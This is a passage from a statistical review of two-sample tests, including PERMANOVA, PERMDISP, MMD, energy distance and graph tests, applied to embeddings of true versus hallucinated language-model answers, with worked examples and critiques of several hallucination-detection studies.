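Σᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² = Σᵢ<ⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|² = n Σ|rᵢ|² − |Σrᵢ|² = n Σ|rᵢ|².

An analyst can therefore measure variation around a centre without computing the centre. For N answers in two groups, the calculation uses three sums of squares.

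- The total, SS_T, is the sum of all squared pairwise distances divided by N.
- The within-group part, SS_W, is the sum of squared distances among the true answers divided by n₁, plus the same sum for the hallucinated answers divided by n₂.
- The between-group part, SS_A, is SS_T − SS_W.

The statistic, called pseudo-F because it does not follow the usual F distribution, is

F = SS_A / (SS_W/(N − 2)).

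For example, three true answers might lie at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and three hallucinated ones at (3, −3), (3, 0) and (3, 3).

1. The squared distances among the true answers are 1, 1 and 4. Their sum is 6, and dividing by 3 gives 2.
2. Those among the hallucinated answers are 9, 9 and 36. Their sum is 54, and dividing by 3 gives 18, so SS_W = 20.
3. The nine squared distances between the groups add up to 141. All 15 add up to 201, and dividing by 6 gives SS_T = 33.5.
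4. SS_A is therefore 13.5, and F = 13.5/(20/4) = 2.7.

There are 20 ways to assign three "true" and three "hallucinated" labels to six points. The real labelling and the one that swaps the two group names give the largest F, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with two groups of three. For a test at the 0.05 level with larger groups, Anderson recommends at least 1,000 shuffles, ten times as many as Ricco and colleagues used in APORIA.

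The ratio SS_A/SS_T, known as R², serves as an effect size. Here it is 0.40, so the labels account for 40% of the variation.

With Euclidean distances and two groups, SS_A equals D² multiplied by n₁n₂/N. Shuffling the labels does not change SS_T, so F increases with D, and PERMANOVA gives the same p-value as a permutation test on the distance between the two means. The Bai–Saranadasa statistic also gives this p-value if the analyst shuffles labels instead of using the normal distribution. All three tests can therefore reject because of unequal spread alone, as Chung and Romano showed for such tests.

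### PERMDISP

A companion test, PERMDISP, compares only the spread of the groups. *Distance-Based Tests for Homogeneity of Multivariate Dispersions* (Anderson, 2006) extended Levene's test, which compares how far single numbers lie from their group's mean, to multivariate data. The analyst finds the centre of each group, replaces each observation with its distance to that centre, and uses an ordinary analysis of variance to compare the groups' average distances (Gijbels and Omelka, 2012, *Testing for homogeneity of multivariate dispersions using dissimilarity measures*).

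In the six-point example, the distances are 1, 0 and 1 for the true answers and 3, 0 and 3 for the hallucinated ones. The averages are 0.67 and 2, and the analysis of variance gives F = 1.6 and p = 0.27. Six points are too few to establish even a threefold difference in spread. Moving one group sideways would not change any of these distances, so a difference in centres cannot affect the PERMDISP result. To preserve this property when computing a permutation p-value, the analyst subtracts each group's centre from its points, shuffles the resulting deviations between the groups, and recalculates the centres and distances after each shuffle.

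A group's centre can be its mean or its spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the group's members. PRIMER-e's *Test based on medians*, part of the manual for a statistics program used by ecologists, recommends the mean with permutation p-values, based on Anderson's simulations. But vegan's *Multivariate homogeneity of groups dispersions (variances)*, the help page of an R package, reports that this combination rejects the null hypothesis too often, and the package now uses the spatial median by default.

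The same page describes a bias that matters for small groups of unequal size. A group's estimated centre lies closer to its answers than the real centre does, so the distances come out too short. For the mean, they are about 1.7% too short with 29 answers and 0.4% with 121. This small difference matters in a round normal cloud with 384 dimensions, because all the distances to the centre are nearly equal. If both groups came from that cloud, a test with the standard F distribution and no correction would find a difference in spread about 40% of the time. Multiplying the distances by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects the bias. Shuffling the deviations largely avoids it, because the same shortening is present in every shuffle.

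Gijbels and Omelka propose comparing the average distance between answers within each group instead, which doesn't require a centre. Their method accounts for the dependence between distances that share an answer by estimating the uncertainty of each average from the variation between answers.

PERMDISP measures spread as the average distance to the centre, which is not quite the same as variance. The round cloud and the four tight clumps from the earlier toy case have equal covariance matrices, but the average distance to the centre is 1.25 in the cloud and 1.41 in the clumps. With enough answers, PERMDISP would report a difference in spread, although the groups differ only in shape.

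### Unequal groups with unequal spread

Sources disagree on what PERMANOVA tests. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) describes the null hypothesis as equal centres and equal dispersions, whereas PRIMER-e's *Multivariate Behrens-Fisher problem* describes it as equal centres only. The group sizes determine which description fits better.

The reason is visible in the average of D². If the centres coincide, the real labels give V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂ on average. After a shuffle, both groups are random mixtures of all the answers, with a variance of about (n₁V₁ + n₂V₂)/N. The average of D² over the shuffles is then

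V₁/n₂ + V₂/n₁.

The group sizes have changed places, which makes no difference if n₁ = n₂. If the smaller group is more spread out, the real labels tend to give a larger D² than the shuffled ones, so the test rejects too often. The test rejects too rarely if the larger group is more spread out, because the real labels then tend to give a smaller D².

Anderson and Walsh (2013), in *PERMANOVA, ANOSIM, and the Mantel test in the face of heterogeneous dispersions*, found this pattern in simulations. Unequal spread hardly affected PERMANOVA when the groups were equal in size, but the test was unreliable when they were not. Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2017), in *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses*, then proposed a corrected statistic. With two groups and Euclidean distances, it simplifies to

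F₂ = D² / (V̂₁/n₁ + V̂₂/n₂).

F₂ compares the same quantities as the Chen–Qin test, but as a ratio instead of a difference. If the centres are equal, F₂ is close to 1 on average for both the real and the shuffled labels, so the comparison is fair again. The table shows how often each version rejected at the 5% level in the 2017 simulations, when the centres were equal and one group had ten times the variance of the other in each of five dimensions.

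| Group sizes | More spread out | Original F | Corrected F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | either group | 4.6–5.4% | 4.6–5.4% |
| 20 and 40 | the larger | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 20 and 60 | the larger | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 20 and 40 | the smaller | 25.8% | 4.9% |
| 20 and 60 | the smaller | 44.6% | 6.0% |

ANOSIM, a related test that ranks the distances before comparing them, rejected the null hypothesis in all 1,000 simulations with two groups of 20. A significant ANOSIM result is therefore evidence of different centres only if the analyst can rule out a difference in spread.

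A typical question in APORIA has 29 true answers and 121 hallucinated ones. Suppose the hallucinated answers have twice the standard deviation of the true ones, so that V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 4. With equal centres, D² would average 0.068 for the real labels and 0.146 for the shuffled ones. The centres would have to be about 0.28 apart for the real average to equal the shuffled one. PERMANOVA would therefore miss many real differences between centres. A significant result would still be fairly strong evidence of such a difference, since the unequal spreads make significance less likely when the centres are equal.

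In many dimensions, much smaller differences in spread can matter, because D² varies little from sample to sample. For example, suppose the true and hallucinated answers form two round normal clouds in 384 dimensions with the same centre. PERMANOVA at the 5% level almost never rejects if the 121 hallucinated answers have a standard deviation 10% larger than that of the 29 true ones, but it rejects about half the time if the true answers have the larger standard deviation. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which should weaken the effect but not reverse it.

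The direction of the error can also change from question to question. When a model answers mostly correctly, the hallucinated answers are the smaller group, and if they are still more scattered, PERMANOVA rejects too often. A count of significant results over all of APORIA's combinations of model and question would therefore mix tests that reject too often with tests that reject too rarely. The study does not establish that the hallucinated answers are always more scattered.

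An analyst can avoid the problem by using F₂, or by drawing a random 29 of the 121 hallucinated answers to make the groups equal in size. But discarding answers makes a real difference between the centres harder to see, because it raises the chance part of D² (from 0.068 to 0.172 in the example with V₂ = 4).

### Reading the two tests together

PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks* recommends using PERMDISP alongside PERMANOVA and describes three of the four possible outcomes as clear. Those three are less clear when the groups of answers differ in size.

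| PERMANOVA | PERMDISP | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Not significant | The centres probably differ |
| Not significant | Significant | The spread differs, and there is no evidence about the centres either way if the larger group is more scattered |
| Significant | Significant | The spread differs, and the centres may differ too |
| Not significant | Not significant | No evidence of a difference in centre or spread |

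A significant PERMANOVA with a non-significant PERMDISP suggests that the groups differ in centre only if PERMDISP had enough power to detect a difference in spread. PRIMER-e's *Multivariate Levene’s test (Bumpus’ sparrows)* applies PERMDISP to body measurements of 49 sparrows caught in a storm. The average distance to the centre was 1.73 for the birds that survived and 2.23 for those that died, but p was 0.055. A 29% difference in spread can therefore go undetected in a sample of that size, and a much smaller difference can distort PERMANOVA when the groups are unequal in size.

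If PERMANOVA and PERMDISP are both significant, the group sizes help to interpret the result. When the larger group is more scattered, the unequal spread makes PERMANOVA less likely to reject, so a significant result still points to different centres. Anderson and colleagues accept that inference but call it indirect, and prefer to run F₂. When the smaller group is more scattered, the PERMANOVA result may be due entirely to the difference in spread, and F₂ is needed to test whether the centres differ. F₂ is also the right follow-up when only PERMDISP is significant.

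F and G can differ even if both tests give non-significant results. For example, true answers might vary mainly along one direction and hallucinated ones along another, with the same centre and the same overall spread, and neither test is designed to detect that difference.

*Quantifying the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Engineered Cardiac Microbundles* (2026), a study of laboratory-grown heart tissue, uses the two tests together. Some comparisons were significant in PERMANOVA but showed no difference in spread, which suggests that the centres differed. However, the experimental condition explained only a very small part of the variation.

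### Distances between centres on a UMAP map

In *A novel hallucination classification framework*, Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko compare centres without any of these tests. They took 500 questions from a public data set and compared its reference answers with correct and hallucinated answers from Llama 3.1, which wrote the hallucinated ones on request. They then reduced the 384-number embeddings with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, and measured the distances between the average positions of the groups. (The text describes the map as two-dimensional, but the tables of results give three dimensions.)

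In the first of four sets of runs with different random seeds, the average distance was 2.9 between reference and correct answers, 5.9 between reference and hallucinated answers, and 6.4 between correct and hallucinated answers. The other sets gave similar figures. Zavhorodnii and his co-authors call the distance between correct and reference answers "significantly smaller" than the distances involving hallucinations, but they report no hypothesis test, p-value or measure of spread. The seeds vary the starting conditions of the analysis, so agreement between them is evidence that the map is stable, but not that another sample of questions would give the same result.

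The distances on the map are also not distances between embeddings. UMAP works roughly as follows.

1. For each point, it finds the k nearest neighbours. This study used k = 10.
2. It gives each neighbour at distance d a weight of exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. It chooses σ separately for each point, so that the point's weights add up to log₂ k.
3. It gives pairs that are not neighbours a weight of zero.
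4. It arranges the points on the map so that pairs with high weights lie close together and pairs with zero weight lie apart.

If every embedding were ten times as long, d, ρ and σ would be ten times as large and the weights would stay the same. If two groups are already so far apart that no point in one has a neighbour in the other, moving them further apart does not change the weights either. The distance between them on the map then depends on the layout procedure and its settings. One of these settings, "spread", affects the scale of the whole map, and Zavhorodnii and his co-authors set it to 1.2. So the fact that 5.9 is about twice 2.9 does not mean that hallucinated answers lie twice as far from the reference answers as correct ones do.

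UMAP also distorts differences in spread. Because σ adapts to each point's surroundings, a dense group and a scattered one can cover similar areas on the map. UMAP doesn't reliably preserve centres either. The round cloud and the four clumps have the same mean in the original space, but UMAP may place the clumps unevenly around the cloud, which would separate the two centres on the map.

If the hallucinated answers form a separate cluster on the map, most of them probably have other hallucinated answers as their nearest neighbours. That would be evidence that the distributions differ, but it would not show where their centres are. To compare the centres, Zavhorodnii and his co-authors could run PERMANOVA on the original embeddings and shuffle the labels only among answers to the same question. With one true and one hallucinated answer per question, the groups would be equal in size, so unequal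 spread would distort the result only slightly.

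## Which tests can detect any difference between the two groups?

The embeddings of true and hallucinated answers can have the same centre and covariance matrix but still differ in shape. For example, one group can form a single round cloud and the other four clumps. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect needs a test whose power approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, however the two distributions, F and G, differ. The main candidates compare answers two at a time, using similarities, distances or the links of a graph. They all test the null hypothesis F = G, so a rejection doesn't show whether the groups differ in centre, spread or shape.

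### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2γ²)).

It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls to 0.61 at a distance of γ and to 0.01 at 3γ. The number γ is the kernel's width. Gretton and colleagues built a two-sample test on kernels in 2012, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

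MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

Here E is the average over random draws, X and X′ are independent draws from F, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from G. MMD² is therefore the average similarity within the true group, plus the average similarity within the hallucinated group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

With the Gaussian kernel, each group can be pictured as a smooth function, the average of Gaussian bumps of width γ/√2 centered on the embeddings of its answers. MMD² is proportional to the squared difference between the two functions, integrated over the whole embedding space.

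To estimate MMD² from n₁ true answers x and n₂ hallucinated answers y, the analyst replaces the three averages with sample averages:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n₁(n₁ − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(n₂(n₂ − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(n₁n₂).

The first two sums leave out each answer's similarity to itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals MMD². The estimate can be negative even though MMD² is never negative.

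Whether a zero MMD means that F and G are equal depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel, the inner product x·y, MMD is the distance between the two means. With (1 + x·y)², MMD is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, so it cannot distinguish the round cloud from the four clumps. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every width, because smoothing two different distributions with a Gaussian never gives the same result.

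The p-value comes from shuffling the labels. The unbiased estimate averages exactly zero over all possible labellings. A positive value therefore can't be explained by small-sample bias, which could inflate the Wasserstein distance W in APORIA, but it could still be due to chance.

### Choosing the width

With a characteristic kernel, MMD is positive whenever F and G differ, but it can be too small to detect if the kernel width γ is poorly chosen. The median rule, a common choice, sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled data. This rule doesn't use the labels, so γ stays the same in every shuffle and the test remains valid.

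The rule can do badly, as it does with the four clumps. The table gives MMD² between the clumps and the round cloud for three widths. The last column gives MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate under shuffled labels, with 50 answers in each group.

| Width γ | MMD² | MMD² in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | about 15 |
| 1.86 (median rule) | 0.003 | about 0.2 |
| 10 | less than 0.000001 | practically 0 |

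The test would almost always detect the difference at a width of 0.3, but would usually miss it at the width given by the median rule. Neighbouring clumps are only about 2 apart, so the wide bumps blur them into a ring that closely resembles the cloud. The median rule gives too large a width here because the median distance reflects the overall size of the data, and the two groups differ at a much smaller scale.

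Trying several widths and reporting the best result raises the false-positive rate. If the null hypothesis were true, at least one of ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would reject it about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring widths are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still above 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p < 0.005 at some width. With 100 shuffles, as in APORIA, no test could reach that threshold.

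MMDAgg (Schrab et al., 2023) combines the widths in a single test. If all widths have equal weight, it works essentially as follows.

1. Choose a set of widths without using the labels, for example from the shortest to the longest distances in the pooled data.
2. Compute MMD² at every width, for the real labels and for each shuffle.
3. At each width, find how high the real labelling ranks among the shuffled ones, and keep its best rank over all widths.
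4. Find the best rank of each shuffled labelling in the same way.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the real labelling's best rank is among the top 5% of these best ranks.

The shuffled labellings are tested at the same widths as the real one, so the comparison is fair. It is also less strict than a Bonferroni correction, because the shuffles reproduce the correlation between the widths. For the four clumps, MMDAgg would need only one suitable width in its set, but its threshold at each width would be somewhat stricter than if it tested that width alone.

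In another approach, by Liu and colleagues in 2020, the analyst trains a neural network to find a kernel that separates the groups. The analyst must then run the test on answers that were not used in training. For a typical question in APORIA, splitting the data in half would leave about 15 true answers for each step.

### Energy distance

Energy distance, developed by Székely and Rizzo, avoids the choice of a width by using ordinary distances:

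energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

The energy distance is twice the average distance between the groups, minus the average distance within each. If two true answers lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two hallucinated ones at 3 and 5, the average distance between the groups is 3.5. The distances within the groups are 1 and 2, leaving out each answer's zero distance to itself, so the energy distance is 2 × 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 4.

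1. The four distances between the groups are 3, 5, 2 and 4. Their average is 3.5, and twice that is 7.
2. If the zero distance of each answer to itself counts, the average is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 within the true group and (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1 within the hallucinated group.
3. The statistic is 7 − 0.5 − 1 = 5.5.

There are six ways to label two of the four points as true. The real labelling and the one that swaps the group names both give 5.5, and the other four give 1.5. So p = 2/6 = 1/3, and with two answers per group, no two-sided version of this test could give a smaller p-value. Leaving out the zero distances from each point to itself changes the values to 4 for the first two labellings and −2 for the other four. These values average zero, as for the unbiased MMD estimate, and the p-value is the same.

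In one dimension, energy distance equals twice the area under the squared difference between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. These functions give the share of each group at or below each point, so the area is zero only if the distributions are equal. In the example, the area is 0.25 between 0 and 1, 2 between 1 and 3, and 0.5 between 3 and 5. The total is 2.75, so the energy distance is 5.5.

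The result also holds in many dimensions, as long as the average distances are finite. The length of a vector is proportional to the average length of its projections onto all directions, so energy distance is proportional to the average energy distance between the two groups' projections. If the energy distance is zero, F and G have the same projection in every direction, which is possible only if they are the same distribution.

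In 2013, Sejdinovic and colleagues showed that energy distance and MMD belong to the same family. From a distance one can construct the kernel

k(x, y) = ½(|x − z| + |y − z| − |x − y|),

where z is any fixed point. The terms with z cancel in the formula for MMD², which leaves exactly half the energy distance. The two statistics therefore give the same permutation p-value. Energy distance amounts to MMD with a particular kernel, so the analyst has still chosen a kernel, even without setting a width. This kernel mostly reflects large-scale structure, so a Gaussian kernel of a suitable width can have more power against fine detail like the four clumps.

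If every distance in the energy distance is raised to the same power between 0 and 2, the result is still zero only for equal distributions. At exactly 2, the result is twice the squared distance between the centres and reflects no other difference between the groups. This is why PERMANOVA, which squares the distances, compares centres. Giving PERMANOVA the square roots of the Euclidean distances turns it into the energy test, because squaring restores the original distances. The between-group sum of squares then equals the energy distance (with self-distances) multiplied by n₁n₂/(2N).

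### APORIA's ratio of 1.13

APORIA's ratio of between-group to within-group distance is energy distance in another form. For each combination of model and question, Ricco and colleagues computed 2A/(B + C), where A is the average distance between the groups, B the average within the true group and C the average within the hallucinated group. The energy distance is 2A − B − C, so

2A/(B + C) = 1 + (2A − B − C)/(B + C).

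The ratio is thus one plus the energy distance divided by the sum of the two within-group averages. In the four-point example without self-distances, it is 7/3, or 1 + 4/3. An average of 1.13 means the energy distance is, on average, 13% of that sum. Unlike the tests based on within-group distances, this ratio responds to a shift between the groups.

The ratio, averaged over questions, ranged from 1.08 for Gemma-2-9B to 1.21 for Yi-1.5-9B. With each of three other encoders, the overall average was between 1.10 and 1.13. For one randomly chosen question, Ricco and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,495 answers. The ratio was 1.15 with either judge's labels, although the two sets of labels had a correlation of only 82%.

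The main analysis, however, gives only averages and standard deviations of the ratio, with no null distribution. The standard deviation of 0.11 describes how much the ratio varies between questions, not how much it would vary by chance.

A bound that Székely and Rizzo use for the energy test gives a rough idea of how large a difference chance could produce. Let Q be the energy distance, including self-distances, divided by the average distance in the pooled data and multiplied by n₁n₂/N. If F = G, Q averages 1 in large samples and exceeds 3.84 at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, a ratio of 1.13 gives a Q of about 7, and chance would produce a Q at least that large at most about 1% of the time. With 5 true and 145 hallucinated answers, the same ratio gives a Q of about 2.3, and the bound rises to 13%. So a ratio of 1.13 is good evidence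 of a difference for a question with typical group sizes, but not for the most unbalanced questions in the data. A permutation test would give an exact p-value for each question.

A reliable difference between the groups may still be hard to interpret. If two round normal clouds of equal spread differ only in their centres, a ratio of 1.13 means very different things in different dimensions:

- On a line, the centres are 0.73 standard deviations apart, and the best boundary misclassifies 36% of the answers.
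- In 384 dimensions, the centres are about 14.6 standard deviations apart, and the clouds hardly overlap at all.

Real embeddings lie between these extremes because their coordinates are correlated. A difference in spread could also produce the ratio. For two groups of points in 384 dimensions with the same centre, the ratio is 1.05 when one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, and 1.13 when it is 3.2 times the other's.

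Ricco and colleagues also report that the ratio rises to 7.26 after they project the answers onto the direction that best separates the two groups. A null distribution is even more necessary for this figure, because they used the labels to choose the direction. With 150 answers in 384 dimensions, some direction may separate the groups well even if the labels are shuffled. A fair permutation test would have to find a new best direction after each shuffle.

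### Tests based on graphs

MMD and energy distance use the size of every distance. Other tests use the distances only to determine which answers to link, then count the links that join a true answer to a hallucinated one. If F = G, the links are independent of the labels, but if the two groups occupy different regions, few links join them.

**Friedman and Rafsky's test (1979)** uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of N − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all the answers. The statistic is the number of links between answers with different labels. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 5, the tree links each point to the next. The real labelling has one link between the groups, from 1 to 3. The other labellings have two or three, so p is again 1/3.

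**The nearest-neighbour test**, which Schilling studied in 1986, finds the k closest answers to each answer in the pooled data and counts how many share its label. A high count is evidence of a difference. The analyst must choose k, often a small number such as 1, 3 or 5.

**Rosenbaum's cross-match test (2005)** divides all the answers into pairs so that the total distance within the pairs is as small as possible. If N is odd, it leaves out one answer. The statistic is the number of pairs with one true and one hallucinated answer. In the example, the pairs are 0 with 1 and 3 with 5, so the statistic is 0 and p is again 1/3.

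The three tests differ in what determines their null distribution. For the cross-match test it depends only on the sizes of the two groups. The probability of exactly a mixed pairs is

2ᵃ (N/2)! / [C(N, n₁) · a! · ((n₁ − a)/2)! · ((n₂ − a)/2)!],

where C(N, n₁) is the number of ways to choose n₁ answers from N. The analyst can therefore get an exact p-value without shuffling, for any encoder and any distribution of answers. For the other two tests the null distribution also depends on the graph, for instance on whether a few answers have many links. Shuffling the labels while keeping the graph fixed still gives a valid p-value, and large-sample formulas exist as well.

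Repeated answers complicate all three tests because their vectors are at distance zero from each other, so several trees, neighbours or pairings may be equally good. The p-value remains valid if the analyst breaks these ties without looking at the labels, but breaking them differently may change the result.

The number of links expected by chance depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The table compares a typical APORIA question with one that has groups of equal size.

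| Test | What it counts | Expected by chance, 29 true and 121 hallucinated | Expected by chance, 75 and 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Rafsky | Links between the groups, out of 149 | 46.8 | 75 |
| Nearest neighbours | Neighbours with the same label | 69% | 50% |
| Cross-match | Mixed pairs, out of 75 | 23.6 | 37.8 |

In a set of 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, 69% would have a nearest neighbour with the same label by chance, so observing 69% is not evidence that the two groups occupy separate regions.

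Imbalance between the group sizes also reduces power. In the cross-match test with 29 and 121 answers, a result of 17 or fewer mixed pairs is significant at the 0.05 level and happens by chance 2.4% of the time. With 5 true answers and 145 hallucinated ones, the number of mixed pairs can only be 1, 3 or 5. Three or fewer occur by chance 6.6% of the time, so the result is significant only if four of the five true answers are paired with one another. Imbalance also affects MMD and energy distance, whose estimates vary by chance about 1.6 times as much with 29 and 121 answers as with 75 and 75.

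The Friedman–Rafsky test has a further problem when one answer has many links and the groups differ in size. Suppose a generic answer in the middle of the cloud links to 40 others, and the rest of the tree consists of simple chains. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, about 8 of those 40 links run between the groups if shuffling labels the central answer hallucinated, and about 32 if it labels it true. This one label raises the standard deviation of the total number of links between the groups from 3.8, its value for a tree without branches, to 10.2. With 75 answers in each group, about 20 of the 40 links run between the groups either way, and the standard deviation stays near 6. A weighted version by Chen, Chen and Su (2018) largely removes the problem by counting the links within each group separately and giving more weight to those in the smaller group. For 29 and 121 answers, the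 weights are 0.81 and 0.19.

Graph tests respond to overlap and not to distance. Henze and Penrose proved in 1999 that, for distributions with densities f and g, the share of links between the groups in the minimum spanning tree approaches

2pq ∫ fg/(pf + qg),

where p and q are the proportions of answers in the two groups. The value is 2pq if the distributions are equal, smaller if they differ, and zero if they do not overlap. Once two groups are completely separate, moving them further apart increases the energy distance but hardly changes the number of links between them. This can be an advantage when a few off-topic answers lie very far from the rest, since they have little influence on the count.

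### Two uses of MMD that answer another question

Two studies from June 2025 use MMD to detect hallucinations, but neither compares a group of true answers with a group of hallucinated ones.

In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) looked for hallucinations in machine translation. In one example, the model translated a German sentence praising a selection of techno and house music into an English sentence about friendly hotel staff. The model's default translation comes from beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. For each source sentence, they also generated 25 random translations at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, where higher temperatures make the output more random. They then calculated the MMD between the default translation and each set of 25.

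If the model has a clear best translation, samples at the lowest temperature should resemble the default translation, and MMD should grow as the temperature rises. Without a clear best translation, the default may differ from the samples even at low temperature, and MMD may first fall and then rise. The method flags a translation as hallucinated if MMD is not smallest at the lowest temperature.

The best version found 85% of the hallucinations in LFAN-HALL, a set of 3,413 German-to-English translations of which about 8% are hallucinated. Its precision, the share of flagged translations that are hallucinated, was 13.4%, so it must have flagged about half of the set. On Halomi, which covers nine languages and has a hallucination rate of about 26%, the version with the highest recall found 82.5% of the hallucinations with a precision of 28.1%. It must also have flagged roughly three quarters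 of the correct translations, so it was only slightly better than flagging translations at random. A simpler method based on the average log-probability of the translation found as many hallucinations on LFAN-HALL, with a higher precision of 18.9%.

Each comparison is between one default translation and 25 random ones, and neither sample is selected by whether its translations are correct. The null hypothesis would be that beam search and random sampling produce the same distribution of texts. Rejecting it would show that the two procedures behave differently for that sentence, which could happen whether the default translation is right or wrong. Mitsuzawa and Garreau use MMD as a score, without calculating a p-value, and check its accuracy against human labels.

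Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev (2025), in *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, studied models that answer from a supplied text, such as retrieved documents. They compared the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt with those of all the tokens in the answer. These hidden states came from individual attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each produce their own vector for every token. The researchers expected hallucinated answers to lie further from the prompt, but found that they tended to lie closer. Their explanation is that the model rephrases its input without much computation when it hallucinates, though they did not test this directly.

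Oblovatny and colleagues measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random grounded one, where 0.5 is chance. Across three models and four data sets, AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 with a fixed kernel and from 0.66 to 0.99 with a trained one. They also tested a version of Ricco's 2025 method, which uses distances between BERT embeddings. Its AUC averaged 0.52, close to chance, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.59.

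The finding that hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt may not hold for most attention heads. Oblovatny and colleagues used labelled training data to select up to six heads per model, preferring those in which a small distance to the prompt best predicted hallucination. The AUC values suggest that the pattern in the selected heads carries over to new answers, but they don't cover the other heads.

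Their kernel is the negative of a distance raised to a power, and they chose both the distance and the power by searching over several options. With Euclidean distance and a power of 1, their MMD² is energy distance, and with a power of 2 it is twice the squared distance between the centres. With another of the distances, the largest difference in any single coordinate, MMD² is not guaranteed to be positive when the distributions differ. This matters less for a detector, which only needs a useful score, than for a hypothesis test.

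The null hypothesis here would be that the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens have the same distribution. This is almost certainly false whether the answer is true or hallucinated, because a question and its answer are different kinds of text. The MMD measures each answer's distance from the prompt, but two answers at the same distance may lie on opposite sides of it. To test whether the embeddings of true and hallucinated answers differ, Oblovatny and colleagues would need to represent each answer as one vector and run a permutation test on the MMD between the two labelled groups.

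## What do hundreds of dimensions do to the tests?

Energy distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel will detect any difference between true and hallucinated answers if the number of answers keeps growing while the number of dimensions stays fixed. In APORIA, each question has at most 150 answers, and each embedding has 384 dimensions. A permutation test is still valid, because exchangeability doesn't depend on the dimension, but the test can lose much of its power and may miss some kinds of difference almost entirely.

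### Nearly equal distances

Suppose each answer's embedding has d independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two answers is the sum of d squared differences, each averaging 2, so it averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With 384 coordinates, the squared distance averages 768 with a standard deviation of 55, and the distance itself averages 27.7 with a standard deviation of 1.0. In two dimensions, the distance averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Going from 2 to 384 coordinates therefore makes distances about 16 times as long but hardly more variable, an effect called distance concentration.

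Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) note in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* that if the centres of two such clouds are a distance |m| apart, the average squared distance between the groups is 2d + |m|². If the centres are three standard deviations apart, the best boundary misclassifies only 7% of the answers. In one dimension, the average distance is then 3.02 between the groups and 1.13 within them. In 384 dimensions, the average squared distance is 777 between the groups and 768 within them. The average distance is 27.9 between the groups and 27.7 within them, a difference of about a sixth of the standard deviation of a single distance. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the average distances differ by only 0.02.

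Differences in spread become easier to see in hundreds of dimensions. If the hallucinated answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the same centre as the true ones, distances average 33.2 within the hallucinated group, 27.7 within the true group and 30.6 between the groups. Each kind of distance varies by only about 1, so almost every answer, true or hallucinated, has a true answer as its nearest neighbour. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, only about 20% would share a label with their nearest neighbour, compared with 69% by chance. A graph test that rejects only when this share is unusually high would miss the difference.

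### Fair alternatives

A test can still detect a small change in the average distance because it averages over thousands of pairs. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that power in simulations can rise or fall with dimension, depending on how the difference between the groups changes. Suppose the groups' centres are at 0 and 1 on a line. When the simulation adds coordinates, the second centre can move to (1, 0, …, 0), which keeps the centres 1 apart, or to (1, 1, …, 1), which puts them 19.6 apart in 384 dimensions. Earlier simulations that used (1, 1, …, 1) had found that MMD lost power only slowly.

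Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and means that differ by m, this divergence is |m|²/(2σ²), so the comparison is fair if |m| and σ stay fixed. In their simulations of fair alternatives, the power of the MMD test fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried, both when the means differed and when the variance of one coordinate differed.

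The loss is easy to calculate for PERMANOVA, a permutation test on the distance between the means. The table assumes 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, with embeddings drawn from spherical normal distributions of equal variance whose means are one standard deviation apart.

| Dimensions | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 384 | 21% |

Every coordinate adds noise to the distance between the sample means, but only one contributes to the real difference. To give a test 80% power, the centres of the two groups would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations apart in one dimension and about 1.8 in 384 dimensions.

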